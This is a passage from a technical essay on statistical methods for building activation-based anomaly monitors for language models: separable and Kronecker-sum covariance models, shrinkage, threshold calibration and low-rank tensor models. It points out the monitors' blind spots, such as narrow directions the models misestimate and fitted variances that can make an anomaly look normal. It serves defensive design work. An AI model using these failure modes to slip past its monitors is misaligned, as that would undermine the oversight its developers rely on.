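A monitor fitted to 200 texts would overstate deviations in the worst direction by a factor of 25. I would not trust an unmodified fit to fewer than about 2,000 texts.

The theorem of Franks and colleagues for two factors points the same way without assuming that either factor is known. Up to constants, it requires

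n ≥ (D/L) · max(log D, log² L)

and then bounds the error by √(D/(nL)) · log L for the feature factor and √(L/(nD)) · log L for the layer factor. An error of ε means that the estimated variance in every direction is within a factor e^ε of the true one. This is the right kind of guarantee for a monitor, because narrow directions count as much as wide ones. It also holds however unequal the variances are. For this model the condition comes to about 1,500 texts times an unspecified constant. The bound for the layer factor is 128 times smaller than the bound for the feature factor, so nearly all the difficulty lies in C.

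The theory is much less settled for the whole array. Each text now supplies 3,200 rows for estimating C, so two texts are enough to make the update invertible, or three if they are also used to estimate the mean. But the theorem for three factors requires n ≥ 9D³/(LTD), or about 47,000 texts, again up to a constant. Franks and colleagues leave open whether D² could replace D³ in this condition, which would reduce the requirement to about 12 texts.

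### Why tokens are not extra texts

It is tempting to treat 200 texts of 100 tokens as 20,000 samples and estimate C directly. Franks and colleagues warn that the columns of one table may be so strongly correlated that they amount to a single sample, and the same goes for tokens. If the variances are equal and the correlations between tokens are B[t, t′], averaging over T tokens gives a covariance estimate as precise as one from

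T² / Σ B[t, t′]²

independent samples, where the sum runs over all pairs t and t′. Suppose the correlation between neighbouring tokens is 0.8 and falls by the same ratio with each further step. Then 100 tokens are worth about 22 samples. If every pair of tokens has a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the whole text has one subject and one style, they are worth 3.9, and no text, however long, is worth more than 4.

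Zhan and Katzfuss saw a similar effect in simulations. They estimated one factor by treating points along the other axis as independent replicates. Adding more points did not remove the error, because the new points lay in the same small area as the old ones and were increasingly redundant.

If the separable model is true, whitening with the correct position factor would make the 100 tokens worth 100 samples again. But suppose that differences in subject matter and differences between tokens within a text move the activations along different directions. The calibration set then contains only 200 samples of the variation in subject matter, and whitening cannot add more. The figure of 32 rows per text in the two-factor model has the same weakness, because it counts 32 highly correlated layers as 32 independent samples.

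### Shrinkage

Sampling noise makes the smallest estimated variances too small and the largest too large. Shrinkage moves them back towards their average m by mixing the sample covariance S with the identity matrix:

S_α = (1 − α) S + α m I

Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, mix the sample covariance matrix with a scaled identity matrix to get an estimate that can be inverted without magnifying its errors. They give an explicit formula for the mixture with the smallest squared error in the covariance matrix when the numbers of examples and variables are both large. The method does not assume a Gaussian distribution or any pattern in the correlations.

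Squared error depends mostly on the directions with large variance, while the Mahalanobis distance a monitor uses depends mostly on those with small variance. In the earlier two-layer example, a shrinkage weight of α = 0.1 raises the smaller variance from 0.05 to 0.145, and the score of the text with readings (1.5, −1.5) falls from 90 to 31. This helps if the 0.05 was an artefact of having few examples, but makes the monitor less sensitive if it was real. A few coordinates with very large variances would also raise the average m used to shrink all the others, so it makes sense to standardise the coordinates first.

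In an earlier version of *Near Optimal Sample Complexity for Matrix and Tensor Normal Models*, Franks, Oliveira and colleagues (2021) combined shrinkage with the flip-flop algorithm. They mixed the identity matrix into the sample covariance of the whole table, which in practice means adding a multiple of the identity at every step of the algorithm. Any positive weight α on the identity gives a unique fit, even from a single table.

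Franks and colleagues compared shrinkage with KGlasso and Gemini, which look for precision matrices with few nonzero entries. The test used one 25 × 50 table, and in each true factor a single direction had far more variance than the rest. Shrinkage beat both methods over a broad range of α, and both did worse than guessing the identity matrix. When both true precision matrices were sparse, Gemini had a smaller squared error than shrinkage. Shrinkage was also about 400 times faster than Gemini on a 100 × 200 table, taking 0.08 seconds instead of 34. These simulations are small, and Franks and colleagues left choosing α by cross-validation to later work.

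### Sparse and banded factors

A zero in a precision matrix means that two variables are independent once we know all the others. Methods like KGlasso and Gemini assume that most entries are zero and penalise the rest. Zhan and Katzfuss instead put the zeros in the Cholesky factor of the precision matrix. They order the variables along each axis and assume that each depends on the earlier ones only through at most m chosen neighbours. Estimating the factor then takes one small regression per variable. With 30 neighbours, C would need about 127,000 numbers instead of 8.4 million, and each update of the two-factor model would be well defined even with a single text.

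The simulations used tables with 30 rows. With 60 columns, the method was at least as accurate as its competitors at every sample size, and its advantage was largest with few tables. With ten tables, the ordinary maximum likelihood fit got worse as the second axis approached the maximum length for which that fit exists. However, the test data suited the method because each variable was a point on a plane and correlations fell with distance, so the nearest neighbours were the right ones to choose.

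Layers and tokens have a natural order. If the residual stream were a running total of independent updates, one neighbour per layer would describe the layer factor exactly, and one neighbour per position is also enough for a position factor with correlations ρ^|t − t′|. But these two factors are small and already easy to estimate. The hidden-coordinate factor is the hard one to estimate, and hidden coordinates have no natural order. Zhan and Katzfuss suggest choosing neighbours by their correlations in such cases, but those correlations have to be estimated from the same scarce data. A precision matrix that is sparse in one basis is also usually dense in another.

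Banding keeps the covariances near the diagonal and sets the rest to zero, while tapering shrinks covariances gradually with distance from the diagonal. Both assume that variables far apart in the ordering are almost uncorrelated, which *Cross-Validated Loss-Based Covariance Matrix Estimator Selection in High Dimensions* (2021) describes as common in time series. Zhang, Shen and Kong (2020), in *Covariance Estimation for Matrix-valued Data*, make this assumption about both factors of a separable covariance. Their method does not require Gaussian data, and they offer a robust version for heavy-tailed data.

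*Localization Estimator for High Dimensional Tensor Covariance Matrices* (2026) explains that the standard theory assumes a limit on each covariance that depends on the distance |i − j| between the two indices. This assumption might be reasonable for tokens but is hard to defend for the other axes. For example, we could renumber a transformer's hidden coordinates, and rearrange its weights to match, without changing what the network computes. There is therefore no particular reason to expect coordinate 7 to be more correlated with coordinate 8 than with coordinate 3,000.

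Layers are ordered, but the correlation between them falls slowly with distance. In a running total of independent updates of equal variance, layers 10 and 32 still have a correlation of 0.56. Setting the correlations between distant layers to zero can even produce an invalid covariance matrix. For example, if three layers have unit variance and neighbouring layers have a correlation of 0.95, setting the correlation between the first and third to zero gives x₁ − x₂ + x₃ a variance of −0.8.

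### Fitting fewer coordinates

A designer can also reduce the 4,096 coordinates to, say, 256 before fitting. If the same 256 × 4,096 matrix P does this at every layer, the covariance becomes A ⊗ PCPᵀ, which is still separable. Eight texts are then enough to make the update invertible if the mean is known. With 200 texts, the estimated variances range from 0.64 to 1.44 times the true ones, compared with 0.04 to 3.2 without the reduction.

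Reducing the activations to 256 coordinates keeps all 32 layers, so the monitor can still detect when two layers stop varying together. It assumes that an anomaly remains detectable in those coordinates. Unlike principal components, a random projection keeps some of every direction, but it mixes low-variance directions with high-variance ones that may mask them.

For the layer factor alone, dropping coordinates can be close to optimal. Franks and colleagues show that when nL is much smaller than D, no method can estimate A as well as it could if C were known. They achieve the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, by keeping only about nL / log² L of the coordinates and fitting the model to those. For 200 texts, this is around 500 coordinates, up to an unspecified constant. One could estimate A from a few hundred coordinates, hold it fixed, and use shrinkage for the full C. With only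 200 texts, however, I would rather reduce the number of coordinates and apply shrinkage to what remains.

### Setting the alarm threshold

For the two-factor model, the chi-square rule described earlier gives a threshold of 132,266 for a 1% false positive rate. This threshold is useless when the factors are estimated. With 200 calibration texts and no shrinkage, new normal texts score about 364,000 on average, and all of them would be flagged. Even with 10,000 calibration texts, more than four in five normal texts would exceed the threshold.

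The calibration texts' scores are no better as a guide. At the maximum likelihood estimate, they average exactly 131,072 regardless of the number of texts, because the factors were fitted to those same texts.

Holding texts out of the fit avoids this and makes few assumptions. If the threshold is the 20th highest of 200 held-out scores, a new normal text from the same source exceeds it with probability 20/201, or just under 10%, whether or not the activations are Gaussian. But the held-out texts are then unavailable for the fit. A designer with 200 texts needs 130 for a unique fit of the full two-factor model, which leaves at most 70 for the threshold.

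Leave-one-out scoring uses the texts more fully by fitting the factors 200 times, each time leaving out one text and scoring the omitted text. At five rounds per fit, this takes about as much computation as running the language model on the 200 texts. The scores are biased upward when data are scarce, because a fit to 199 texts gives new texts higher scores than a fit to 200. For the unshrunk model, the difference averages about 3,300, or 1.4 standard deviations of a new text's score. Under the Gaussian model, a threshold set from these scores to flag 10% of normal texts would flag only about 0.4% and would miss more anomalies. Shrinkage or fewer coordinates would reduce this bias.

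Even without bias, 200 scores leave the false positive rate uncertain. If the true rate is 10%, the number of alarms among 200 normal texts has a binomial distribution, and the standard error of the measured rate is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 200) = 0.021

or 2.1 percentage points. A designer who aims for 10% with 200 held-out scores should expect a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 14%. With only 70 scores the standard error is 3.6 points. Lower targets are harder in relative terms: for a 1% target, the threshold is the second highest of 200 scores, and the true rate could easily be 0.1% or 2.8%. Getting the standard error at 1% down to 0.2 points takes about 2,500 texts.

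A monitor that scores every token needs the same number of texts. If the model is even slightly wrong, the scores within a text are not independent, so 200 texts of 100 tokens provide fewer than 20,000 independent scores. The designer can adjust the scores for any normal differences between positions, take the highest score in each held-out text, and set the threshold from those 200 maxima.

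## Sums of Kronecker products and corrections to separability

Statisticians have relaxed the separability assumption in two main ways. They either add further Kronecker products to the first, or whiten the data with the best separable model and then correct for the remaining structure. The two-axis model of layers and hidden coordinates at one token is enough to show how both work.

### Turning blocks into rows

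Σ can be divided into blocks, one for each pair of layers. Block (l, l′) is the 4,096 × 4,096 table of covariances between the coordinates at layer l and those at layer l′. Writing the entries of each block as one long row and stacking the rows gives the rearranged matrix R(Σ), which has 1,024 rows, one per pair of layers, and 16.8 million columns, one per pair of coordinates. In *Dimension-free Structured Covariance Estimation*, Puchkin and Rakhuba (2024) call the map from Σ to R(Σ) the rearrangement operator.

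If Σ = A ⊗ C, the row of R(Σ) for layers l and l′ contains the entries of C multiplied by A[l, l′]. All the rows are then multiples of a single row, so R(Σ) has rank one. If Σ is a sum of r Kronecker products, R(Σ) has rank at most r. The rank of R(Σ) is called the separation rank of Σ, and it equals the smallest number of Kronecker products that sum to Σ. Here it cannot exceed 1,024.

The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered from largest to smallest singular value. The first r terms add up to the closest matrix of rank r in squared error. Rearranging Σ only moves its entries, so folding the first r terms of the rearranged matrix back into blocks gives the closest sum of r Kronecker products to Σ.

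Consider two layers and two features, all with variance 1. The features have a correlation of +0.5 at layer 1 and −0.5 at layer 2, and nothing at one layer covaries with anything at the other. The rearranged matrix is:

| Pair of layers | Feature 1 with 1 | Feature 1 with 2 | Feature 2 with 1 | Feature 2 with 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
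| 2 and 2 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Its singular values are 2 and 1. Their squares add up to 5, the squared norm of Σ (the sum of its squared entries), so the first term keeps 4/5 or 80% of it. But that term is the identity matrix, in which both correlations are zero. The second term restores them:

Σ = I ⊗ I + diag(1, −1) ⊗ J, where J has 0 on its diagonal and 0.5 off it

At layer 2, the reading (1, 1) goes against the usual correlation, while (1, −1) follows it. Their squared distances are 4 and 1.33 under the true covariance, but the one-term model gives both a score of 2. A monitor could therefore keep most of the squared norm and still fail to distinguish these two texts.

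#### Terms with a direction

The earlier example of a layer that adds a tenth of x₁ to x₂ shows the same problem in a more extreme form. One Kronecker product accounts for 99.75% of the squared norm of the layer's covariance, but representing the covariance exactly requires four, the maximum for a matrix of this size. In one of the four, both factors are skew-symmetric (swapping rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry). This term accounts for only 0.12% of the squared norm, but it encodes the fact that coordinate 1 before the layer predicts coordinate 2 after it, and not the reverse.

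Cavallo, Georgoutsos and Isufi (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Kronecker Covariance Neural Networks*, use Kronecker product terms for time series. They split the covariance between two time steps into a symmetric part, which measures how strongly patterns persist, and a skew-symmetric part, which shows which of two patterns moves first. If covariances depend only on the gap between time steps, 2T − 1 terms represent the covariance over T steps exactly, which would be 199 terms for 100 tokens.

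Far fewer may do if the correlations fade quickly. Tsiligkaridis and Hero (2013), in *Covariance Estimation in High Dimensions via Kronecker Product Expansions*, consider covariances that shrink at least as fast as u^|t − t′| with the distance between steps. In the notation used here, they show that

r ≥ log(TD/ε) / log(1/u)

terms bring the squared approximation error down to ε. With u = 0.8, T = 100, D = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, that is 69 terms.

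### Fitting the terms

Even for one token, the rearranged sample covariance has 1.7 × 10¹⁰ entries. Masak, Sarkar and Panaretos (2020), in *Separable Expansions for Covariance Estimation*, avoid building it by working directly on the data tables. Their method is a form of power iteration, which finds the largest term of a decomposition by repeated multiplication. For mean-subtracted tables X_i it alternates

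A = (1/n) Σ X_i C X_iᵀ

C = (1/n) Σ X_iᵀ A X_i

and rescales the factors after each step. These are the flip-flop updates without the inverses, apart from a constant. After finding the first term, the method subtracts it and looks for the next.

Without the inverses, the fit minimises squared error, so the directions with the largest variance dominate it. Masak and colleagues choose the number of terms by cross-validation, but a monitor designer would do better to choose it by scores on held-out texts than by squared error.

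#### A penalty on the singular values

Tsiligkaridis and Hero let the data determine the number of terms. They look for the matrix R that minimises

‖R(S) − R‖² + λ‖R‖∗

where S is the sample covariance, the first term is the squared error and ‖R‖∗ is the sum of the singular values of R. The solution takes the singular value decomposition of R(S), subtracts λ/2 from every singular value and sets any negative results to zero.

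In the worked example, setting λ = 1 reduces the singular values from 2 and 1 to 1.5 and 0.5. The fitted variances fall to 0.75 and the correlations to ±0.33. At layer 2, (1, 1) still scores 4 and (1, −1) now scores 2, so the scores differ, though by less than under the true covariance. At λ = 2 the second term disappears.

If r is the separation rank of the true covariance, the squared error of the estimate is, with high probability and up to a constant, at most

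r (L² + D² + log M) / n

where M is the largest of L, D and n. For a covariance that needs more than r terms, the bound also includes the squares of the singular values left out. The corresponding rate for the plain sample covariance is L²D²/n, so a model with few terms needs roughly 1,024/r times fewer texts for the same bound. However, this form of the bound applies only when n exceeds L² + D², which here means 16.8 million texts.

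Puchkin and Rakhuba replace the dimensions with effective ranks. The effective rank of a factor is its total variance divided by the variance in its widest direction, so it is small when a few directions dominate. If it is at most 2 for the layer factors and 20 for the feature factors, then 2² + 20² = 404 replaces 16.8 million, and the theorem applies at 95% confidence with 207 or more texts. The theorem also covers many non-Gaussian distributions, but it assumes that every factor is a valid covariance matrix, which excludes skew-symmetric terms.

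The improvement is of limited use for a monitor. Even for a single term, the error bound with 10,000 texts would be about a fifth of the largest variance, times an unspecified constant. This is too loose to show whether the variance in the narrow directions is estimated accurately, since that variance may be a thousandth of the largest.

Wind speeds give some evidence of how many terms real data need. Tsiligkaridis and Hero analysed eight-day windows from 11 Irish weather stations, and the first Kronecker product held 94.6% of the energy in the sample covariance. For a 10 × 10 grid over the United States, it held 85.9%. The first principal component held only 36.3% and 40.9%, respectively. The penalised estimate kept six terms in both cases and predicted the next day's wind better than the sample covariance did. However, in the example of the layer that adds a tenth of x₁ to x₂, the single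 term holds more than 94.6% of the energy and still misses the direction of the computation entirely.

#### Three axes

With token positions included, the rearrangement produces a three-way array instead of a matrix, and truncating a singular value decomposition no longer gives the best sum of r terms. Treating each combination of layer and position as one index restores the two-axis case. Patarusau, Puchkin and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-free Bounds for Covariance Estimation with Tensor-Train Structure*, keep the axes separate and link them in a chain:

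Σ = Σ_j Σ_k A_j ⊗ B_jk ⊗ C_k

In this model, each position factor B_jk connects one layer factor to one feature factor, which allows more interaction between axes than a plain sum of triple products with the same layer and feature factors. A polynomial-time algorithm fits the model, with an error bound that doesn't depend on the dimensions.

### What the extra terms cost

The inverse of a sum of Kronecker products generally has no formula that is quick to compute. Masak and colleagues solve for it with the conjugate gradient method, which repeatedly multiplies by the covariance. They speed this up by using a nearby separable matrix, whose inverse is easy to compute.

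If a three-term model needs 20 rounds of this, scoring one token position takes about 4.3 × 10¹⁰ multiply-adds, 80 times as many as the separable score. That is about 5% of what the 8-billion-parameter model needs to process 100 tokens, but scoring all 100 positions would take more than five times as much computation as running the model.

Two terms are a useful exception. If A₁ and C₁ are valid covariance matrices of full rank, and A₂ and C₂ are symmetric, a standard result in linear algebra gives one transformation per axis that turns A₁ ⊗ C₁ into the identity and A₂ ⊗ C₂ into a diagonal matrix. The transformed readings z[l, d] are then uncorrelated, with variances 1 + λ_l μ_d, and the squared distance is

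d² = Σ z[l, d]² / (1 + λ_l μ_d)

This takes about as much computation as a separable score. In the worked example, λ is ±1 and μ is ±0.5, so the variances are 1.5 and 0.5. The reading (1, 1) at layer 2 becomes a single value of √2 along a direction with variance 0.5, so its score is 4, as before.

#### Negative variances

A truncated sum may not be a valid covariance matrix at all. Take three layers and three coordinates with uncorrelated readings, where each coordinate varies most at its own layer:

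| Variance | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Layer 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Layer 3 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 |

The best two-term approximation keeps 97.8% of the squared norm but gives coordinate 3 a variance of −0.064 at layer 1. A deviation there would lower the score, so an anomaly could make a text look more normal.

The penalised method does better here because subtracting 0.298 from each singular value also removes the third term, but leaves the variance of 0.01 unchanged and all the others positive. In their simulations, Tsiligkaridis and Hero always found the penalised estimate to be positive definite, with positive variance in every direction. Their proof covers only n ≥ LD, or 131,072 texts, and relies on every factor being positive definite. The second term of the worked example has no such factors, so designers should check the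 fitted matrix directly.

### A sensor network that detects people

The closest precedent for using these models in a monitor is *Regularized Block Toeplitz Covariance Matrix Estimation via Kronecker Product Expansions* (Greenewald and Hero, 2014), which analysed recordings from 14 wireless sensors in a laboratory at the University of Michigan. Each sensor transmitted every half second for 30 minutes while the other 13 recorded the signal strength, giving 182 measurements per time step. People walking through the room disturbed the signals, and a camera recorded when they were there.

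Greenewald and Hero joined ten consecutive time steps into one window of 1,820 variables. They estimated the covariance from 200 consecutive time steps without disturbances, which contain only 191 overlapping windows. The detector flagged windows with a large Mahalanobis distance. They tested only windows that were more than 75% normal or more than 75% anomalous.

Their model adds a diagonal correction to the sum of Kronecker products:

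Σ = Σ_i T_i ⊗ S_i + I ⊗ U

The time factors T_i are constant along each diagonal, because the effect of a time gap should not depend on when it occurs. The diagonal matrix U allows for noise in individual sensors, which raises their variances without adding correlation. Finally, the method shrinks the whole estimate towards a multiple of the identity, using the Ledoit–Wolf weight.

They compared this estimator with the sample covariance, ordinary Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, an unshrunk Kronecker expansion and a robust shrinkage estimator with and without Kronecker structure. The Kronecker methods with shrinkage had the best curves of recall against false positive rate. Using ten time steps also clearly beat applying the robust estimator to one time step at a time.

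This result is encouraging for a joint monitor because the calibration data were scarce and the detector used the same distance. But it comes from one room and one set of calibration frames, with 1,820 variables instead of 131,072. A person crossing the room may also disturb many radio links at once, and a joint score works best when an anomaly affects many variables.

#### Robust versions

A few extreme windows can dominate a sample covariance. The robust version of the estimator first scales every window to length 1, giving vectors s_i, and then repeats the update

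Σ ← (p/n) Σ_i s_i s_iᵀ / (s_iᵀ Σ⁻¹ s_i)

where p is the number of variables. The denominator gives less weight to windows that lie far out under the current estimate. The algorithm also fits a single Kronecker product and shrinks it towards the identity. In simulations with 100 variables and ten time steps, Greenewald and Hero found that this version was the most accurate when the data had heavy tails.

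A second paper, Greenewald and Hero's *Robust Kronecker Product PCA for Spatio-Temporal Covariance Estimation* (2014), models Σ as a sum of a few Kronecker products plus a sparse matrix Γ, which corrects individual entries that the products don't fit. The nonzero entries of Γ can be anywhere. The algorithm alternates between reducing the singular values of the Kronecker part and reducing the entries of Γ, setting the small ones to zero. This correction might suit a transformer in which a few coordinates behave unlike the rest, but it would not suit one whose correlations change gradually from layer to layer, because nearly every entry would need correcting.

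### What remains after separable whitening

Hoff, McCormack and Zhang (2022), in *Core Shrinkage Covariance Estimation for Matrix-variate Data*, start from a different notion of the best separable approximation. Among all separable matrices K, they choose the one that minimises

log|K| + trace(K⁻¹Σ)

With enough data, the flip-flop algorithm converges to this K even if the true covariance is not separable. Write K = GGᵀ, where G is itself a Kronecker product. Whitening Σ with G leaves the core covariance

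Ω = G⁻¹ Σ G⁻ᵀ

and Σ = GΩGᵀ. The core is the identity exactly when Σ is separable. Otherwise it contains only structure that averages out: its feature covariance, averaged over layers, is the identity, and so is its layer covariance averaged over features. In the worked example K is the identity and the core is Σ itself, since correlations of +0.5 and −0.5 average to zero.

The core also determines how a separable monitor behaves when the true covariance is not separable. Normal texts still have an average score of exactly p, the number of variables. If the data are Gaussian and the core's eigenvalues have variance v, the standard deviation of the scores is √(1 + v) times the expected √(2p). In the worked example, the average stays at 4, but the variance of the scores is 10 instead of 8. Setting the threshold from held-out texts accounts for this wider spread but does not restore the lost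 sensitivity.

#### Shrinking towards separability

Hoff and colleagues estimate the covariance by mixing the sample covariance S with the fitted separable matrix K:

Σ̂ = (1 − w) S + w K

This shrinks the sample core towards the identity. An empirical Bayes method chooses w. It treats the true covariance as a random draw centred on a separable matrix and estimates from the data how tightly such draws cluster around it. If S looks almost separable, w is close to 1. In simulations with 35 and 221 variables, the mixture was about as accurate as the separable fit when data were scarce and approached the best possible mixture when data were plentiful. On average, w was too high, because the method compares S with the separable matrix that fits it best.

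They also tested it on recordings of ten spoken words. Each recording was a 99 × 13 table of sound features, and the classifier picked the word with the smallest Mahalanobis distance plus the logarithm of the determinant. With about 1,960 training recordings per word and 100 test recordings, the average accuracies were:

| Covariance estimate | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sample covariance | 32.3% |
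| Separable | 46.8% |
| Partly pooled across words | 59.8% |
| Core shrinkage | 62.9% |

The separable model was wrong enough to cost 16 percentage points, yet it still beat the unrestricted estimate with 1.5 recordings per variable.

A transformer monitor would have far fewer texts per variable. With 200 texts, S describes variation in at most 200 directions, so the mixture is cheap to invert. Let z be the whitened new text, and let Z be the matrix with the n whitened calibration texts as its columns. Then

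d² = (1/w) [‖z‖² − zᵀZ (ZᵀZ + (wn/(1 − w)) I)⁻¹ Zᵀz]

This needs only about 5% more computation than the separable score at one token. However, the correction can only increase variance relative to wK in those 200 directions, and the remaining 130,872 or so still use the separable model scaled by w. The correction can stop known kinds of normal variation from setting off the alarm, but it cannot find directions in which normal texts vary much less than the separable model predicts.

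#### A core of fixed rank

Sung (2025), in *Covariance estimation for matrix-variate data via fixed-rank core covariance geometry*, assumes that the true core has a simple form:

Ω = (1 − λ) FFᵀ + λI

FFᵀ is a core matrix of fixed rank r, and λ measures how close the covariance is to separable. The method fits the separable part, F, and λ in turn. In Sung's numerical tests, the method outperformed existing estimators for tables of data.

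The rank must exceed L/D + D/L. With L = 32 layers and D = 4,096 coordinates, the model needs at least 129 directions, which take up 68 megabytes, about twice as much as the separable factors. Reducing the activations to 256 coordinates first lowers the minimum to 9. Scoring still takes little compute, for the same reason as with core shrinkage. The model also has the same blind spot as core shrinkage, because all directions outside F share a single multiplier λ.

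### Kronecker sums

The similar-sounding Kronecker sum is a different assumption. It adds one matrix per axis instead of multiplying them:

A ⊗ I + I ⊗ C

A Kronecker sum used as a covariance describes data made of two independent parts, one correlated only across layers and the other only across coordinates. Its separation rank is at most two. A coordinate at one layer has zero covariance with every other coordinate at every other layer, which fits a residual stream poorly. If two coordinates have a correlation of 0.5 at one layer and the next layer barely changes them, each will also be correlated with the other's value at the next layer.

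*The Bigraphical Lasso* puts the Kronecker sum on the precision matrix instead:

Σ⁻¹ = Ψ ⊗ I + I ⊗ Θ

Each reading can now depend directly only on the same coordinate at other layers and on other coordinates at the same layer, so it has 4,126 possible neighbours instead of 131,071. Different coordinates at different layers can still be correlated through these links. The method penalises the entries of Ψ and Θ so that many become zero. It also avoids O'Hagan's Markov property, so other coordinates at one layer can help predict a coordinate at the next.

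For a mean-subtracted table X, the squared distance splits into two parts:

d² = trace(XᵀΨX) + trace(XΘXᵀ)

The first part measures each coordinate's profile across the layers, and the second measures each layer's pattern across the coordinates. The precisions of the two factors therefore add, whereas a separable model multiplies them. If the largest precisions are 20 for the layers and 2 for the coordinates, the narrowest direction has a precision of 22 instead of 40. This makes the score less sensitive to simultaneous errors in both factors, but also to a text that is unusual along both axes.

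A layer that adds a tenth of x₁ to x₂ also violates this model. Even with some noise in the update, x₁ before the layer and x₂ after it depend on each other directly, but the Kronecker sum sets the precision matrix entry for this pair to zero.

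## Low-rank tensor models of activations

Low-rank tensor models describe each normal activation array as a mixture of a few fixed patterns plus noise. The covariance then follows from how much the strengths of those patterns vary between texts. The two standard versions are the Tucker decomposition and the canonical polyadic (CP) decomposition.

### Tucker and CP decompositions

For layers and hidden coordinates at one token, a Tucker model writes the mean-subtracted table of text i as

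X_i = U G_i Vᵀ + E_i

The r_L columns of U are patterns over the layers, and the r_F columns of V are patterns over the hidden coordinates. All texts share them. Each text has its own core G_i, an r_L × r_F table with one weight for every combination of a layer pattern and a feature pattern. E_i is noise with variance σ² in every cell. If the core entries have covariance matrix Ω, the whole table has covariance

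Σ = (U ⊗ V) Ω (U ⊗ V)ᵀ + σ²I

With five layer patterns and 64 feature patterns, the model requires about 314,000 numbers, compared with 8.4 million for a separable covariance. It is also more flexible within the chosen patterns, because Ω can be any covariance matrix.

A CP model allows fewer combinations:

X_i = Σ_r c_ir a_r b_rᵀ + E_i

Each of its R components ties one layer profile a_r to one feature direction b_r, and c_ir is the strength of that component in text i. If the strengths are uncorrelated and have variances v_r, then

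Σ = Σ_r v_r (a_r a_rᵀ ⊗ b_r b_rᵀ) + σ²I

which is a Kronecker expansion with factors of rank one, plus noise. Both models can cover token positions as well, with a third set of patterns.

*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl et al., 2026) explains that the two models have opposite weaknesses. For CP, finding the smallest number of components R that reproduces an array exactly is NP-hard, so users choose R by rule of thumb, and some arrays have no best approximation with R components. But an exact CP decomposition is usually unique. With three axes and R = 20, it is unique if any 14 columns of each factor matrix are linearly independent. An investigator can then read off the layers and feature direction of each component.

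Tucker patterns are not unique, because rotating the columns of U and applying the inverse rotation to the core gives the same array. This makes individual patterns hard to interpret, but it doesn't affect a Mahalanobis distance, which depends only on the subspace the patterns span.

### Tucker-2 as a separable projection

Stacking the tables of n texts gives an array with three axes: texts, layers and hidden coordinates. A Tucker-2 model compresses two of the three, here the layers and the coordinates, and leaves one core for each text. The usual way to fit it is the higher-order singular value decomposition (HOSVD):

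1. Compute Σ X_i X_iᵀ, a 32 × 32 matrix, and take its r_L leading eigenvectors as U.
2. Compute Σ X_iᵀ X_i, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, and take its r_F leading eigenvectors as V.
3. Compute the core G = Uᵀ X V for each text.

The two sums are, up to a constant factor, flip-flop updates with the other factor set to the identity matrix. The flattened core equals (U ⊗ V)ᵀ times the flattened table, so the projection matrix is a single Kronecker product. This assumes less than a separable covariance does, because it restricts which directions the model keeps but not how activations vary along them.

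If the covariance is separable, each component from ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) on the flattened table is the product of one layer pattern and one feature pattern. Flat PCA can keep the 320 products with the most variance, whereas Tucker-2 has to keep a complete 5 × 64 grid of products. If the covariance is not separable, flat PCA can also find directions that are not products, but it has to estimate far more parameters.

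### Two anomaly scores

A monitor can derive two scores from the projection. The distance within the subspace is the Mahalanobis distance of the core, which is large when a text combines the usual patterns in unusual strengths. The reconstruction error is the squared length of the part that the patterns cannot reproduce. If the columns of U and of V are orthonormal, it is simply

‖X − U G Vᵀ‖² = ‖X‖² − ‖G‖²

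Let g be the core written as a list. Under the Tucker covariance, the squared Mahalanobis distance of the whole table combines both scores:

d² = gᵀ (Ω + σ²I)⁻¹ g + (‖X‖² − ‖G‖²) / σ²

This takes about 2 million multiply-adds per token, less than 1% of the number needed for the separable score. Ω is a 320 × 320 matrix, so estimating it from only 200 calibration texts still requires shrinkage.

The model's main weakness is its single noise variance σ², because the directions outside the subspace rarely all have the same variance. If we keep one pattern per axis in the earlier example with two layers and two coordinates, HOSVD selects the sum over the layers and the sum over the coordinates, which together hold 73% of the variance. Consider one text whose activations are (1, −1) at layer 1 and (−1, 1) at layer 2, and another whose activations are (1, −1) at both layers. Both have a core of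 zero and a reconstruction error of 4, which about one in 20 normal texts exceeds. The low-rank model therefore scores them the same, although their full squared distances are 160 and 4.1.

Giving each discarded direction its own variance would restore the difference, but those are the variances that are hard to estimate. Dropping the low-variance directions, or giving them all the same variance, avoids false alarms from bad estimates, but it also loses any information those directions would have provided.

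#### How much the narrow directions matter

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, measured this loss for an image classifier trained to sort small photographs into ten classes, with pictures of house numbers as the anomalies. They split the squared distance into one term for each principal component and scored images with only some of the terms. The network's final layer had 512 features, and the nine principal components with the largest variance accounted for about 70% of the total.

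| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Components 1–9 | 88.09% |
| Components 10–512 | 94.05% |
| All 512 components | 93.92% |
| Ordinary distance from the mean | 89.33% |

(These percentages are the AUROC multiplied by 100.) Detection depended entirely on the low-variance directions, even though they were nearly useless for the network's own task. A new classifier reached 94.1% accuracy using only the first nine components and 20.5% using only the others.

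A network trained on ten classes is likely to concentrate its useful variance in about nine directions, so the split may be less clean in a language model. For detecting defects in images, *Heuristic Hyperparameter Choice for Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) proposes keeping only the directions with the least variance, because the defects are subtle.

Activation variance can be even more concentrated in language models. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a single direction holds 87% to 93% of the variance at layers 3 to 8 of Pythia-160M, a small open model. In randomly initialised copies of the model, no direction at those layers holds more than 5%. In GPT-2, two of 768 directions hold 90% of the variance after block 3, but *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that projecting the activations onto those two directions ruins the model's predictions.

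Results vary more across models than this suggests. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) describes a similar test on GPT-2's final layer, where keeping only the 32 highest-variance directions raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 29.3 to 269. In three other models, whose variance is spread more widely, the highest-variance directions were roughly the ones that mattered most for the output. *Variance Is Not Importance*, using a different measure, found only 4% overlap in Mistral between the 128 highest-variance directions and the 128 that best linked a middle layer to the last one.

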